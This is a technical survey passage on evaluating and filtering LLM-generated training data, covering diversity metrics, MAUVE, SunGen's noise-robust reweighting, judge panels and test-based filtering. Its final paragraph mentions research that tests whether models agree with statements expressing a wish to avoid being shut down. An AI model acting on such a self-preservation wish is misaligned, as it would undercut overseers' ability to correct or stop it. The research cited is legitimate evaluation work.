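The table gives the results for both invented datasets. For B, whose reviews differ in length, the similarity of two reviews is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of their word counts.

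| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Self-BLEU-4 (lower is more diverse) | 0.54 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate rate at 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Vendi score, from 1 to 4 | 2.03 | 3.96 |
| Log determinant (higher is more diverse) | −3.12 | −0.04 |

B scores far better on every diversity measure, even though its labels are no more accurate than coin flips. The formulas for these measures don't include the label y. Strings of random words would score at least as high.

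In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 embedding-based measures track diversity. They split diversity into variety (how many topics there are), balance (how evenly the texts are spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the topics are). They then built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one component at a time in five steps, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. No measure did so reliably for all three components. Graph Entropy, which is based on a network linking the embeddings, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 across the three. The Vendi score averaged 0.77. The log determinant ordered disparity perfectly on simulated points but reached only 0.24 on real sentences. Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance because it did much worse on text than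 several alternatives, although its weaknesses varied with the embedding model.

Measures of diversity can disagree. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), the average pairwise distance was 0.9713 for human text and 0.9507 for generated text, which suggested almost equal diversity, but the vocabulary of the human text grew much faster as the number of texts increased.

### Resemblance to real text

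One way to compare generated texts with gold data is to sort both into the same categories and compare the shares. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the gold shares P from the generated shares Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)]

summed over the categories c. It is 0 when the shares are equal. Suppose that 50% of real reviews are mainly about acting, 30% about plot and 20% about music, while the generated shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, because real reviews discuss music and generated ones never do. In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) is only 0.29, because everything in the generated reviews also occurs in real ones. A paper that reports "the KL divergence" without the direction leaves out half the information.

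*MAUVE*, a score that dates from 2021, avoids the infinite values and uses both directions. The procedure is:

1. Compute embeddings for the gold and generated texts and group them all into clusters.
2. Let P and Q be the shares of gold and generated texts in each cluster.
3. For many weights w between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = wP + (1 − w)Q.
4. For each mixture, plot the point with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a fixed constant.
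5. Report the area under the resulting curve.

The area is 1 when P and Q are equal and approaches 0 when they don't overlap. In the example above, an equal mixture gives KL(P‖R) = 0.06 and KL(Q‖R) = 0.12, both finite. The area depends on the embedding model, the number of clusters and the number of texts, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Because it is a single number, it also can't show whether the generated texts are unrealistic or merely leave out some kinds of real text.

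Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, separate these two faults. Their fidelity score starts from the average distance d between each generated text and its nearest gold text. For the diversity score, they find W, the average distance under the cheapest matching that uses every gold text equally. With κ as the average distance between gold texts,

fidelity = exp(−d/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − d)/κ)

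Suppose half the gold reviews are about comedies and half are about westerns, with the two groups ten units apart, and every generated review is identical to a gold comedy review. Then d is 0 and fidelity is a perfect 1. The matching has to pair half the generated reviews with westerns, so W is 5. Since κ is also 5, diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37. This diversity score measures coverage of the gold data, so adding odd texts that no real reviewer would write doesn't raise it.

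*Entity recall*, a simpler test of coverage, is the share of the names in the gold data that also occur in the generated data. It is easy to interpret, but it rises with the number of generated texts, and a generator that memorised the gold data would score very well.

A simpler measure, included in Zhang and colleagues' survey, compares the average embedding of each dataset. It ignores how varied the examples are, so a thousand copies of one typical review could score almost as well as a thousand real reviews. Word statistics have similar problems. In *SynAE* (2026), a study of generated test data for AI agents, adding more real examples to the prompt steadily brought the vocabulary and word frequencies closer to those of real data but did not always improve overall quality.

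### ZeroGen's decoding experiment

Ye and colleagues varied how the generator, GPT2-XL, picks its words and measured diversity, correctness and utility each time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, while top-k sampling draws from the k most likely words. ZeroGen's default is nucleus sampling with a 90% cutoff. Greedy decoding could still produce different texts because each prompt contained a different passage or, on IMDb, apparently a different film title.

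The last two columns give the students' scores on gold test data. The gold rows show the same students trained on the full gold training sets.

| Dataset | Training texts | Self-BLEU | Correctness | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Greedy | 0.92 | 99.67 | 74.40 | 54.70 |
| IMDb | Top-k, k = 5 | 0.59 | 94.46 | 79.50 | 57.30 |
| IMDb | Top-k, k = 40 | 0.25 | 84.91 | 83.70 | 72.24 |
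| IMDb | Top-k, k = 80 | 0.20 | 84.11 | 83.70 | 71.10 |
| IMDb | Nucleus | 0.15 | 82.53 | 83.40 | 71.80 |
| IMDb | Gold | 0.30 | 92.42 | 87.24 | 84.60 |
| SQuAD | Greedy | 0.55 | 31.07 | 24.19 | 10.76 |
| SQuAD | Top-k, k = 5 | 0.29 | 18.74 | 25.68 | 13.22 |
| SQuAD | Top-k, k = 40 | 0.17 | 14.57 | 24.70 | 10.11 |
| SQuAD | Top-k, k = 80 | 0.17 | 13.74 | 24.14 | 9.63 |
| SQuAD | Nucleus | 0.16 | 13.30 | 23.93 | 8.83 |
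| SQuAD | Gold | 0.14 | 95.37 | 76.28 | 41.86 |
| QNLI | Greedy | 0.54 | 83.18 | 63.59 | 53.14 |
| QNLI | Top-k, k = 5 | 0.28 | 74.03 | 71.83 | 54.68 |
| QNLI | Top-k, k = 40 | 0.14 | 64.31 | 70.40 | 51.24 |
| QNLI | Top-k, k = 80 | 0.12 | 62.94 | 69.83 | 51.38 |
| QNLI | Nucleus | 0.11 | 63.37 | 70.55 | 51.16 |
| QNLI | Gold | 0.14 | 92.96 | 88.05 | 69.00 |

On IMDb, moving from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling cut Self-BLEU from 0.92 to 0.15. Correctness fell by 17 points, but DistilBERT's accuracy rose by nine points. The reviews generated with greedy decoding scored higher on correctness than real ones (99.67% against 92.42%) but were the worst training data. They probably resembled dataset A, stating the sentiment in the same few words each time.

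On SQuAD and QNLI, the best setting was k = 5, which produces much less varied text than nucleus sampling. Labels are harder to get right on these tasks, so losing correctness does more harm. On SQuAD, going from k = 5 to nucleus sampling lowered correctness from 18.74% to 13.30%, almost a third. DistilBERT's scores differ by only about two points across the four sampling settings on these two tasks, so the exact order may be partly chance. The drop in score with greedy decoding is clearer, at least on IMDb and QNLI.

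More diversity is not always better, even on IMDb. Nucleus samples were more diverse than the gold reviews, with a Self-BLEU of 0.15 against 0.30 (lower is more diverse). Their accuracy was slightly lower than with k = 40, whose Self-BLEU of 0.25 is the closest to gold. Real reviewers reuse many stock phrases, so if generated texts repeat each other less than real ones do, some of the extra variety is probably text that drifts off topic or stops making sense.

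Four experts also judged 100 IMDb texts from each source, for correctness and for naturalness on what appears to be a five-point scale.

| Training texts | Correct, by classifier (%) | Correct, by experts (%) | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 92.42 | 92 | 4.46 |
| Greedy | 99.67 | 91 | 3.55 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 84.91 | 72 | 3.75 |
| Nucleus | 82.53 | 81 | 3.89 |

The experts didn't find greedy texts more correct than gold, and they ranked nucleus sampling above top-k, while the classifier ranked it below. With 100 texts per source, a nine-point gap could be due to chance. The experts also marked off-topic texts as wrong, which the classifier couldn't do. Either way, the choice of checker can matter more than the difference between two sampling methods.

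### How well the measures predict utility

ZeroGen's results rule out using correctness or Self-BLEU alone. Other experiments have looked for a measure, or a combination, that works better.

The strongest correlation comes from Wang and colleagues. They chose between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had GPT-4.1 write many variants of each. This produced seven datasets of about the same size, some based on far fewer original problems than others. They then trained a small Llama model on each dataset. The model's accuracy correlated at 0.973 with their diversity score and at −0.670 with fidelity, though the fidelity correlation is not statistically significant with only seven datasets. Because the experiment deliberately varied diversity but kept the style of the texts the same, fidelity had little chance to affect accuracy, so the result doesn't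 show that fidelity is unimportant.

When datasets differ in many ways at once, the correlations are weaker. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared datasets of 10,000 instructions and answers. Of the measures applied to the instructions, Self-BLEU had the highest correlation with the student's performance, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.58 for the entropy of the answers, but 0.73 for their length alone. A diversity measure that rises with length could therefore correlate with performance even if diversity had no effect.

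Kim and colleagues ran the broadest test, AgoraBench, which compares six generators under identical conditions. It covers three subjects (mathematics, code and general instructions) and three jobs: writing new examples from a few seeds, answering given instructions, and improving existing examples. In each of the nine settings, every generator produced 10,000 examples from the same prompt. The student was always Llama-3.1-8B, and its score was the *performance gap recovered*:

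PGR = 100 · (student − base) / (reference − base)

Base is the untrained student's score, and reference is the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's trained version of the same model. A PGR of 50 means training on 10,000 generated examples improved the student half as much as Meta's training, which reportedly used more than 10 million examples. A negative PGR means training made the student worse.

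| Generator | Own test average | PGR, new examples | PGR, answers | PGR, improved examples | PGR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 15.9 |

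The models that solved problems best did not always generate the best training data. For new coding examples, the 8B Llama model reached a PGR of 55.7, compared with 23.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.6 for the 405B Llama, although the latter two are much better at coding. Kim and colleagues conclude that problem-solving ability and data-generation ability are not strongly correlated. Across the 54 separate results, a generator's problem-solving scores explained less than 10% of the variation in PGR.

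Problem-solving ability may still matter. The two best solvers in the table are also the two best generators on average, and the correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.5, although with only six models this is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

For someone choosing a dataset, it is more useful to know whether the data's own properties predict the student's improvement. Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the answers, the difficulty of the instructions, the average similarity of the texts, and how improbable each answer was under the student model before training. They reduced these measures to five combined factors, which together explained 32.5% of the variation in PGR. The paper also gives a figure of 93.4%, but this appears to be the share of the variation among the measures themselves that the factors preserve, not how well they predict PGR. The generator's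 own test average was also one of the inputs, so the 32.5% doesn't come purely from inspecting the data.

Generated data can score similarly on these measures and still differ widely in PGR. When writing new examples, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received nearly the same average score for answer quality from the GPT-4o judge (4.03 and 4.09 out of 5), but the PGR was 46.8 for GPT-4o and 25.3 for GPT-4o mini.

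Lago and colleagues measured something closer to the student's experience. Following an earlier method for human-written data, they train a model on the dataset and record p, the probability it gives to each example's stored label, after each of T training steps. Each example then gets three numbers:

- confidence, the average of p over the T steps
- variability, the standard deviation of p over the same steps
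- correctness, the share of steps at which the stored label was the model's top choice

This last quantity measures only agreement with the stored label, which may itself be wrong, so it differs from label correctness despite the shared name. If p for a positive review is 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 over three steps, its confidence is 0.7, its variability 0.22 and its correctness 2/3. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy, those with low confidence and low variability are hard, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Ambiguous examples tend to lie near the boundary between labels, where a student has most to learn.

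Generated data can closely resemble human data by these measures and still train a worse model. On SST-5, a film-review task with five grades of sentiment, the examples from Llama had a distribution close to that of the human data, but the student trained on them scored 17 points lower than one trained on human data. This is possible because the student learns from the generated labels, which can be easy to learn even where they differ from the ones people would give.

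Lago and colleagues also trained students on a third of each dataset, selected by these numbers. The third with the highest confidence still produced strong students with human data, but usually not with generated data. For generated data, the third with the highest correctness was a better choice. Apparently, easy human examples still vary in useful ways, while easy generated ones are often repetitive.

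Researchers could settle more of these questions if papers reported several measures for the same data. Zhang and colleagues checked eight well-known works on text data. None explicitly measured diversity or validity (which covers whether texts are well formed), though four partly covered diversity and two partly covered validity. Only one properly checked for overlap with published tests. They present these results as a sample, not an estimate for the whole field. The sample is weak evidence about the methods compared here, since several of the eight works are collections of web text or training techniques, and ZeroGen, which measured both correctness and diversity, is not among them.

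### Why utility is not a fixed number

Utility is the measure closest to what users want, but a dataset's utility can vary widely with the student model, the test set and the number of examples.

Student models differ in how much they have learned before training on the generated data. On IMDb, replacing greedy decoding with top-k sampling at k = 40 improved DistilBERT by 9 points and the LSTM by almost 18. DistilBERT had already learned from ordinary text that "superb" and "great" are related, while the LSTM had to learn it from the reviews. On QNLI, DistilBERT did better with k = 40 and the LSTM with greedy decoding, though the LSTM was close to chance with both. Lago and colleagues found that generated examples were often easy for one student model and hard for another, more so than human-written ones.

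The sizes of the student and the generator also matter. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which added generated text to the general corpora on which language models first train, found larger gains for larger students, but more capable generators helped only up to a point. Two other studies of such corpora found a similar limit. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama produced better data than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one. The threshold was lower in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). For a student with 6.2 billion parameters, raising the generator from 270 million to 1 billion parameters added 2.46 points to the average score, and a further increase to 12 billion added only 0.21. The generators in these studies mostly rewrote existing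 text, which requires less knowledge than writing examples from label names, so the threshold is probably higher for zero-shot generation.

The choice of test set can reverse a ranking. Lago and colleagues tested their SST-5 student models on both SST-5 and Yelp reviews, which come from a different website and are mostly about businesses instead of films.

| Generator | Student on SST-5 (%) | Student on Yelp (%) |
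|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 43.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| Human-written data | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Of the four generators, Olmo produced the best data for SST-5 and the worst for Yelp, and the opposite was true of Gemma. Researchers who tested on only one of these datasets would have chosen the worst generator for the other.

Rankings also depend on how many examples each generator writes. In AgoraBench, when the task was to write new examples, 10,000 from GPT-4o were better than 10,000 from GPT-4o mini in every subject. But 50,000 from GPT-4o mini were better than 10,000 from GPT-4o in mathematics and general instructions, and cost less than a third as much. Comparing datasets of equal size favours expensive generators, even when a cheaper one can produce better data for the same money, and many users care more about cost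 than size.

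## Filtering and weighting generated examples

Filtering removes some generated examples before the student trains on the rest, while weighting keeps them all but gives some more influence on training. Both rely on a quality signal for each example, and both act after generation, so the generator and its prompts stay the same. Other feedback methods, such as ProGen, use the signal to change what the generator produces next.

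Weighted training minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the student's parameters, wᵢ is the weight of example i, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the student gives the stored label less probability. In ordinary training, every weight is 1. Filtering is the special case in which each weight is either 0 or 1.

The evidence used to filter or weight examples usually comes from one of three sources. A student model trained on the data assigns a probability to each stored label, and a low probability may mean that the label is wrong. Language models can judge the examples, alone or as a panel. For code and formal mathematics, a program can run tests or check a proof.

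### Student confidence and loss

The simplest filter trains a student on all the data, then drops the examples to whose stored labels the student assigns the lowest probability. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2022) compared this filter with several others, including the paper's own method, SunGen. GPT2-XL generated the texts using ZeroGen's procedure, and the student was an LSTM. The Amazon reviews are of electronics and the Yelp reviews are of restaurants.

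| Dataset | No filtering | Most confident examples only | Co-Teaching | Meta-Weight-Net | SunGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 71.52 | 79.97 | 72.64 | 71.23 | 84.10 |
| Amazon | 80.48 | 70.44 | 73.53 | 79.25 | 84.22 |
| Yelp | 84.95 | 76.91 | 75.50 | 83.41 | 89.06 |

Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other to train on. Meta-Weight-Net learns how to weight each example based on its loss. It normally needs clean validation data, but here it had only generated data.

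The confidence filter raised the score by 8 points on IMDb but lowered it by 10 on Amazon and 8 on Yelp. A classifier trained on gold data agreed with 76% of the generated labels for IMDb and about 94% for the other two datasets. When so few labels are wrong, most of the examples the filter drops are probably correct but hard to learn. This is consistent with Lago and colleagues' finding that the most confident third of a generated dataset usually made poor training data.

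Loss has a similar weakness. When Gao and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in SST-2, the losses of the correctly and incorrectly labeled examples overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

### How SunGen learns the weights

SunGen doesn't use a fixed rule to turn confidence or loss into a weight. It looks for the weights that produce the best student. Earlier methods did this by testing the student on clean validation data, which a zero-shot user doesn't have. SunGen tests it on generated data instead, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. The procedure is:

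1. Generate a million examples and give each a weight of 0.5.
2. In the inner loop, train the student on the weighted examples with cross-entropy. This is the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the student gives the stored label.
3. In the outer loop, compute the trained student's noise-robust loss on 50,000 generated examples, and adjust every weight in the direction that lowers it.
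4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times.
5. Scale the weights to add up to the desired dataset size, then include each example with a probability equal to its scaled weight.
6. Train the final student on this subset in the ordinary way, without weights.

Step 3 has to work out how a different weight would have changed a student that has already finished training. Retracing the whole training run would be slow, so SunGen considers only the last training step. The adjustment is then roughly

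change in wᵢ ∝ ∇L_val · ∇ℓᵢ

where L_val is the loss on the validation examples, and each gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises a loss fastest. If the product is positive, training on example i also lowers the validation loss, and its weight goes up. A favourable review with the label "negative" mostly pushes the student the wrong way, so its weight goes down. One text that SunGen removed began "One of the worst cult films ever made" and had the label "positive".

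### Why wrong validation labels do little harm

The validation examples contain the same kinds of error as the training examples, so the choice of loss in step 3 is crucial. SunGen uses *reverse cross-entropy*, which swaps the roles of the label and the student's probabilities:

ℓ = −Σₖ fₖ log qₖ

Here fₖ is the student's probability for label k, and qₖ is 1 for the stored label and 0 for the others. Since log 0 is minus infinity, a constant such as −4 replaces it.

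Take a task with two labels, and let p be the probability that the student gives the true one. If the stored label is right, the loss is 4(1 − p). If it is wrong, the loss is 4p. When a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the expected loss is

(1 − e) · 4(1 − p) + e · 4p = 4[(1 − e) − p(1 − 2e)]

As long as e, the share of wrong labels, is below one half, the expected loss falls steadily as p rises, so the best value is p = 1, as it would be with perfect labels. For example, with 30% wrong labels, the expected loss is 1.2 at p = 1 and 1.68 at p = 0.7.

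The expected cross-entropy, −(1 − e) ln p − e ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 1 − e, which is 0.7 here. A student therefore minimizes it by reproducing the error rate, so minimizing it does little to reduce the weight of wrong examples. When Gao and colleagues used cross-entropy in the outer loop, the LSTM scored 74.05% on IMDb, 79.81% on Amazon and 83.90% on Yelp, about the same as without filtering.

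Using mean absolute error as the robust loss gave almost identical results to reverse cross-entropy. This adds little evidence, because the two losses differ only by a constant factor for a single stored label. For the same reason, the value chosen for log 0 only changes the scale of the loss.

One could also train the student directly on the robust loss, reverse cross-entropy, without weights. However, training can stall because reverse cross-entropy lacks ordinary cross-entropy's extra emphasis on examples that the student gets badly wrong. On the full million IMDb examples, direct training reached 81.92%, compared with 78.29% for ordinary cross-entropy and 86.56% for weighted training with SunGen.

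### Results on eight datasets

The first three datasets below contain film reviews. The task in Subj is to decide whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion. AGNews has four news topics, and DBpedia has 14 categories, such as "company" and "village". Each generated training set had 200,000 examples.

| Dataset | LSTM, unfiltered | LSTM, SunGen | LSTM, gold | DistilBERT, unfiltered | DistilBERT, SunGen | DistilBERT, gold |
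|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 71.52 | 84.10 | 84.60 | 84.28 | 89.38 | 87.24 |
| SST-2 | 74.89 | 84.58 | 76.30 | 87.27 | 89.45 | 89.68 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 73.45 | 83.21 | 77.49 | 83.02 | 84.52 | 83.67 |
| Amazon | 80.48 | 84.22 | 86.36 | 87.19 | 89.01 | 92.63 |
| Yelp | 84.95 | 89.06 | 91.30 | 87.58 | 89.19 | 95.42 |
| Subj | 69.15 | 75.85 | 90.20 | 80.45 | 83.25 | 95.95 |
| AGNews | 73.34 | 79.75 | 90.61 | 76.48 | 80.49 | 94.51 |
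| DBpedia | 67.02 | 72.07 | 98.28 | 79.32 | 82.67 | 99.14 |
| Average | 74.35 | 81.61 | 86.89 | 83.20 | 86.00 | 92.28 |

SunGen improved both student models on every dataset. The LSTM's average rose by 7.3 points (9.8% relative) and DistilBERT's by 2.8 points (3.4% relative). Gao and colleagues suspect that DistilBERT gained less because pre-training had already made it less sensitive to wrong labels.

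Part of SunGen's gain comes from having more text to choose from, because it picked its 200,000 examples from a million. An LSTM trained on the whole million without filtering scored 78.29% on IMDb, 82.47% on Amazon and 86.28% on Yelp. Against this baseline, SunGen's gains shrink from 12.6, 3.7 and 4.1 points to 5.8, 1.8 and 2.8, though its subset is only a fifth of the size.

Low weights identify wrong labels. The gold-trained classifier agreed with the labels of fewer than 5% of the 10,000 lowest-weighted IMDb examples. On Amazon and Yelp, though, the selected data trained better students than the unfiltered data, even though it scored lower on correctness (88.87% against 93.58% on Amazon). Gao and colleagues explain that the examples a classifier gets right most easily are often redundant, while informative ones are harder to classify.

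### Three premises

Gao and colleagues prove that SunGen's weights lead to the same student model as clean data would. The proof assumes, roughly, that most labels are right, the errors are not systematic, and the generator covers everything that real data contain.

The assumption that most labels are correct holds for generated reviews but not for every task: most of ZeroGen's SQuAD questions didn't match their answers. The robust loss can tolerate more errors when there are more labels. The limit is an error rate of (K − 1)/K for K labels, or 93% for DBpedia's 14 categories, because the right label can still be the most common one. But that limit assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, and a generator that fails to write about a village when asked is more likely to write about a building than an athlete.

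The second premise is harder to satisfy, because correct labels must be the majority for each kind of text, not only on average. Suppose 10% of the generated reviews are sarcastic and 80% of those have the wrong label, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall error rate is only 17%, but for the sarcastic reviews the expected robust loss is 4(0.2 + 0.6p), where p is the probability the student gives to the correct label. This loss is lowest at p = 0, so a student that can recognise sarcasm learns to be certain of the wrong answer. With cross-entropy it would learn p = 0.2, which is also wrong but less certain. When error rates vary between texts, the proof also assumes that some student could classify every real example perfectly, which excludes tasks where people disagree about the labels.

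The coverage premise is that some weighting function w* turns the generated distribution into the real one:

P_real(x, y) = w*(x, y) · P_generated(x, y)

Gao and colleagues call this reasonable because language models produce a wide range of text, but they don't test it directly. Even when it holds, it can be expensive. Suppose a subtopic makes up 10% of real data but only 1% of 10,000 generated examples. Correct weights are 10 for the 100 examples on the subtopic and 0.909 for the other 9,900. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be worth as much:

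effective size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / 18,182 = 5,500

Almost half the dataset's value is therefore lost, and the student still trains on only 100 different texts about the subtopic. Filtering is more wasteful, because raising the subtopic to 10% without repeating examples would mean discarding all but 900 of the others, leaving 1,000 in total. If the generator produced no examples of the subtopic, weighting cannot add any.

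SunGen would not find these weights, because its validation examples come from the same generator and the subtopic makes up about 1% of those too. The robust loss can compensate for wrong labels, but the procedure has no information about how common each subject is in real text.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the generated validation set with 1,000 gold examples and used ordinary cross-entropy, which should have helped if the proportions were badly wrong. The LSTM scored 82.34% on IMDb, 84.71% on Amazon and 88.83% on Yelp, so gold validation data made little difference. Either the proportions were not the main problem for these reviews, or reweighting could not fix them. On DBpedia, DistilBERT remained 16 points behind its score with gold data even after filtering. One plausible reason is that the generated data lacked some kinds of text.

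A filter can only select from the examples that were generated, whatever signal it uses. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a language model reviewed 31,777 generated questions and answers about German law and kept 23,905. The paper calls this reviewer "strictly subtractive" because it could discard questions but not add new types. Filters meant to increase diversity have the same limit. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a strict diversity threshold left one text classifier with only 197 training examples, too few to learn from. The remedy was to loosen the threshold.

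### Language models as judges

Besides checking labels, a language model can reject texts that are off topic and questions that make no sense. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked generated answers by quality and trained student models on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Ranking with DeepSeek-V3 generally produced better students than random selection. Ranking with a small classifier that uses the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model generally did too, and it took much less compute.

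Judges also miss many bad examples. In *DKL* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated question-and-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those rated 10. This removed 26% of the pairs for one book and 32% for the other, but only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. *FaithLens* (2025) warns that filtering for correct labels can also leave too many easy examples.

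Using several judges is an obvious way to catch more errors. Gao, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LLMs Matches Large LLMs in Data Synthesis*, built a system called GRA (generator, reviewer, adjudicator) from five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each example, GRA assigns the roles at random:

1. One model writes an instruction and an answer.
2. Other models review the instruction. If any of them finds it unreasonable, incomplete or unclear, GRA discards it.
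3. The reviewers score the answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including correctness and relevance.
4. If the average score is below 8, GRA discards the example. If the average is at least 8 and the standard deviation between reviewers is at most 1.5, it keeps the example.
5. If the average is high enough but the reviewers disagree by more than that, another model reads their comments and gives its own score, which must also reach 8.
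6. GRA removes near-duplicates, using embeddings.

GRA's adjudicator can catch errors that the average score misses, but only when the reviewers disagree. In one case, the task was to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by both 3 and 5. The sum is 315, but the generated answer was 90. Two of the three reviewers gave the answer nearly full marks, and the third averaged 4.5. The overall average was exactly 8, enough to pass, but because the reviewers disagreed, the answer went to the adjudicator, which rejected it. If the third reviewer had made the same mistake as the others, GRA would have kept the example.

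Gao, Pei and colleagues trained student models on GRA's data and on data from a single 72-billion-parameter model, then averaged their scores on ten tests. With GRA's data, Qwen2.5-7B students scored 8.8 points higher on average, and Llama-3.1-8B students scored 0.6 points lower. Results varied widely between tests. In one of the Qwen comparisons, the student trained on the large model's data did far better on competition mathematics (55.80 against 33.82) but far worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (37.37 against 65.42). The GRA figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of five rounds of generation, chosen using the same tests.

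These comparisons do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the generators. In a separate test of the filter, review by one small model was barely better than no review, while the full panel did better. Replacing the adjudicator with a majority vote lowered performance by 0.73 points.

More recent work suggests that panels contain less independent evidence than their size implies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. Three of the models were from the same families as GRA's. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth about

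n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. At the same correlation, a panel of three reviewers would be worth 2.1.

Stronger models share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on one set of comparisons, so the three are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time, compared with about 71% for five small models. For filtering, one strong judge may therefore be better than a panel of weak ones, if the user can afford it.

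Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a filter that required complete agreement would let through many wrong labels. In about half of the shared errors, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of the pairs. A student model trained on the surviving examples would tend to learn the same bias towards "contradiction".

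### Running the code and checking the proof

Tests and proof checkers don't share a language model's blind spots, so they should make better filters. For code, the results are surprisingly mixed.

*OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) describes an experiment with 445,618 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for programming problems. A student model trained on all of them solved 54.1% of the problems in a separate test. Training on only the 151,251 solutions that passed their tests lowered this to 47.0%, while training on an equal number that failed every test gave 52.3%. The failed solutions came from harder problems, so the experiment shows that a correctness filter can change the mix of problems enough to do more harm than the errors would. It doesn't show that a wrong solution is better training data than a right one to the same problem. The solutions also include long passages of reasoning, much of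 which may be sound even when the final program fails.

Other experiments also found little benefit from filtering answers. *OpenThoughts* (2025) generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and compared ways of choosing half of them. Students trained on a random half averaged 41.6, while those trained on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), training only on an agent's successful attempts at computer tasks led to a score of 5.06, compared with 12.4 for all attempts, but the unfiltered set was three times as large. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports that on harder tasks, training on successful attempts worked slightly better (55.4 against 53.2) with half as much data, though the gap is about the size of the stated uncertainty.

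Filtering the problems seems to work better than filtering the solutions. Choosing hard questions, or questions that drew long answers, improved the OpenThoughts student models by 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code over random selection. In *FrontierSmith* (2026), a set of 200 generated programming problems filtered for genuinely different possible solutions gave a score of 10.62, compared with 8.57 for another set of 200. In *S³-R1* (2026), leaving unverified questions in the training data made a question-answering model worse. A plausible reason is that an unsolvable question has no useful answer, while a model can still learn from a failed attempt at a good question. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), however, filtering by difficulty reduced performance, apparently because it also reduced the variety of answers.

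Filtering by tests also depends on the quality of the tests, many of which are written by language models. For *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), keeping solutions that passed model-written tests was only slightly better than choosing at random, and a language-model judge did better. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 generated programming tasks that had already gone through two rounds of automatic verification. The reference solution was wrong in 12.7% of them, and so were the expected test outputs. Almost all the wrong outputs came from tasks without a standard input format, which produced tests that expected an empty output. A simple rule could remove these cases once someone had noticed the pattern, but a vote among solutions could not, because the solutions agreed on the empty output.

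Proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem because they verify every step of a formal proof. The formal statement may still not match the problem its author had in mind. Checking also doesn't make the examples more diverse, since a checker accepts every valid proof, even if they all use the same trick.

### Generated and filtered test questions

Filtered data can also serve as test questions. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic generated 154 test datasets for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Many of the tests ask whether a model agrees with statements that express a trait, such as a wish to avoid being shut down. One model wrote statements for and against the trait. A second model estimated how well each statement fitted its label, and the researchers kept the statements with the most confident matches.

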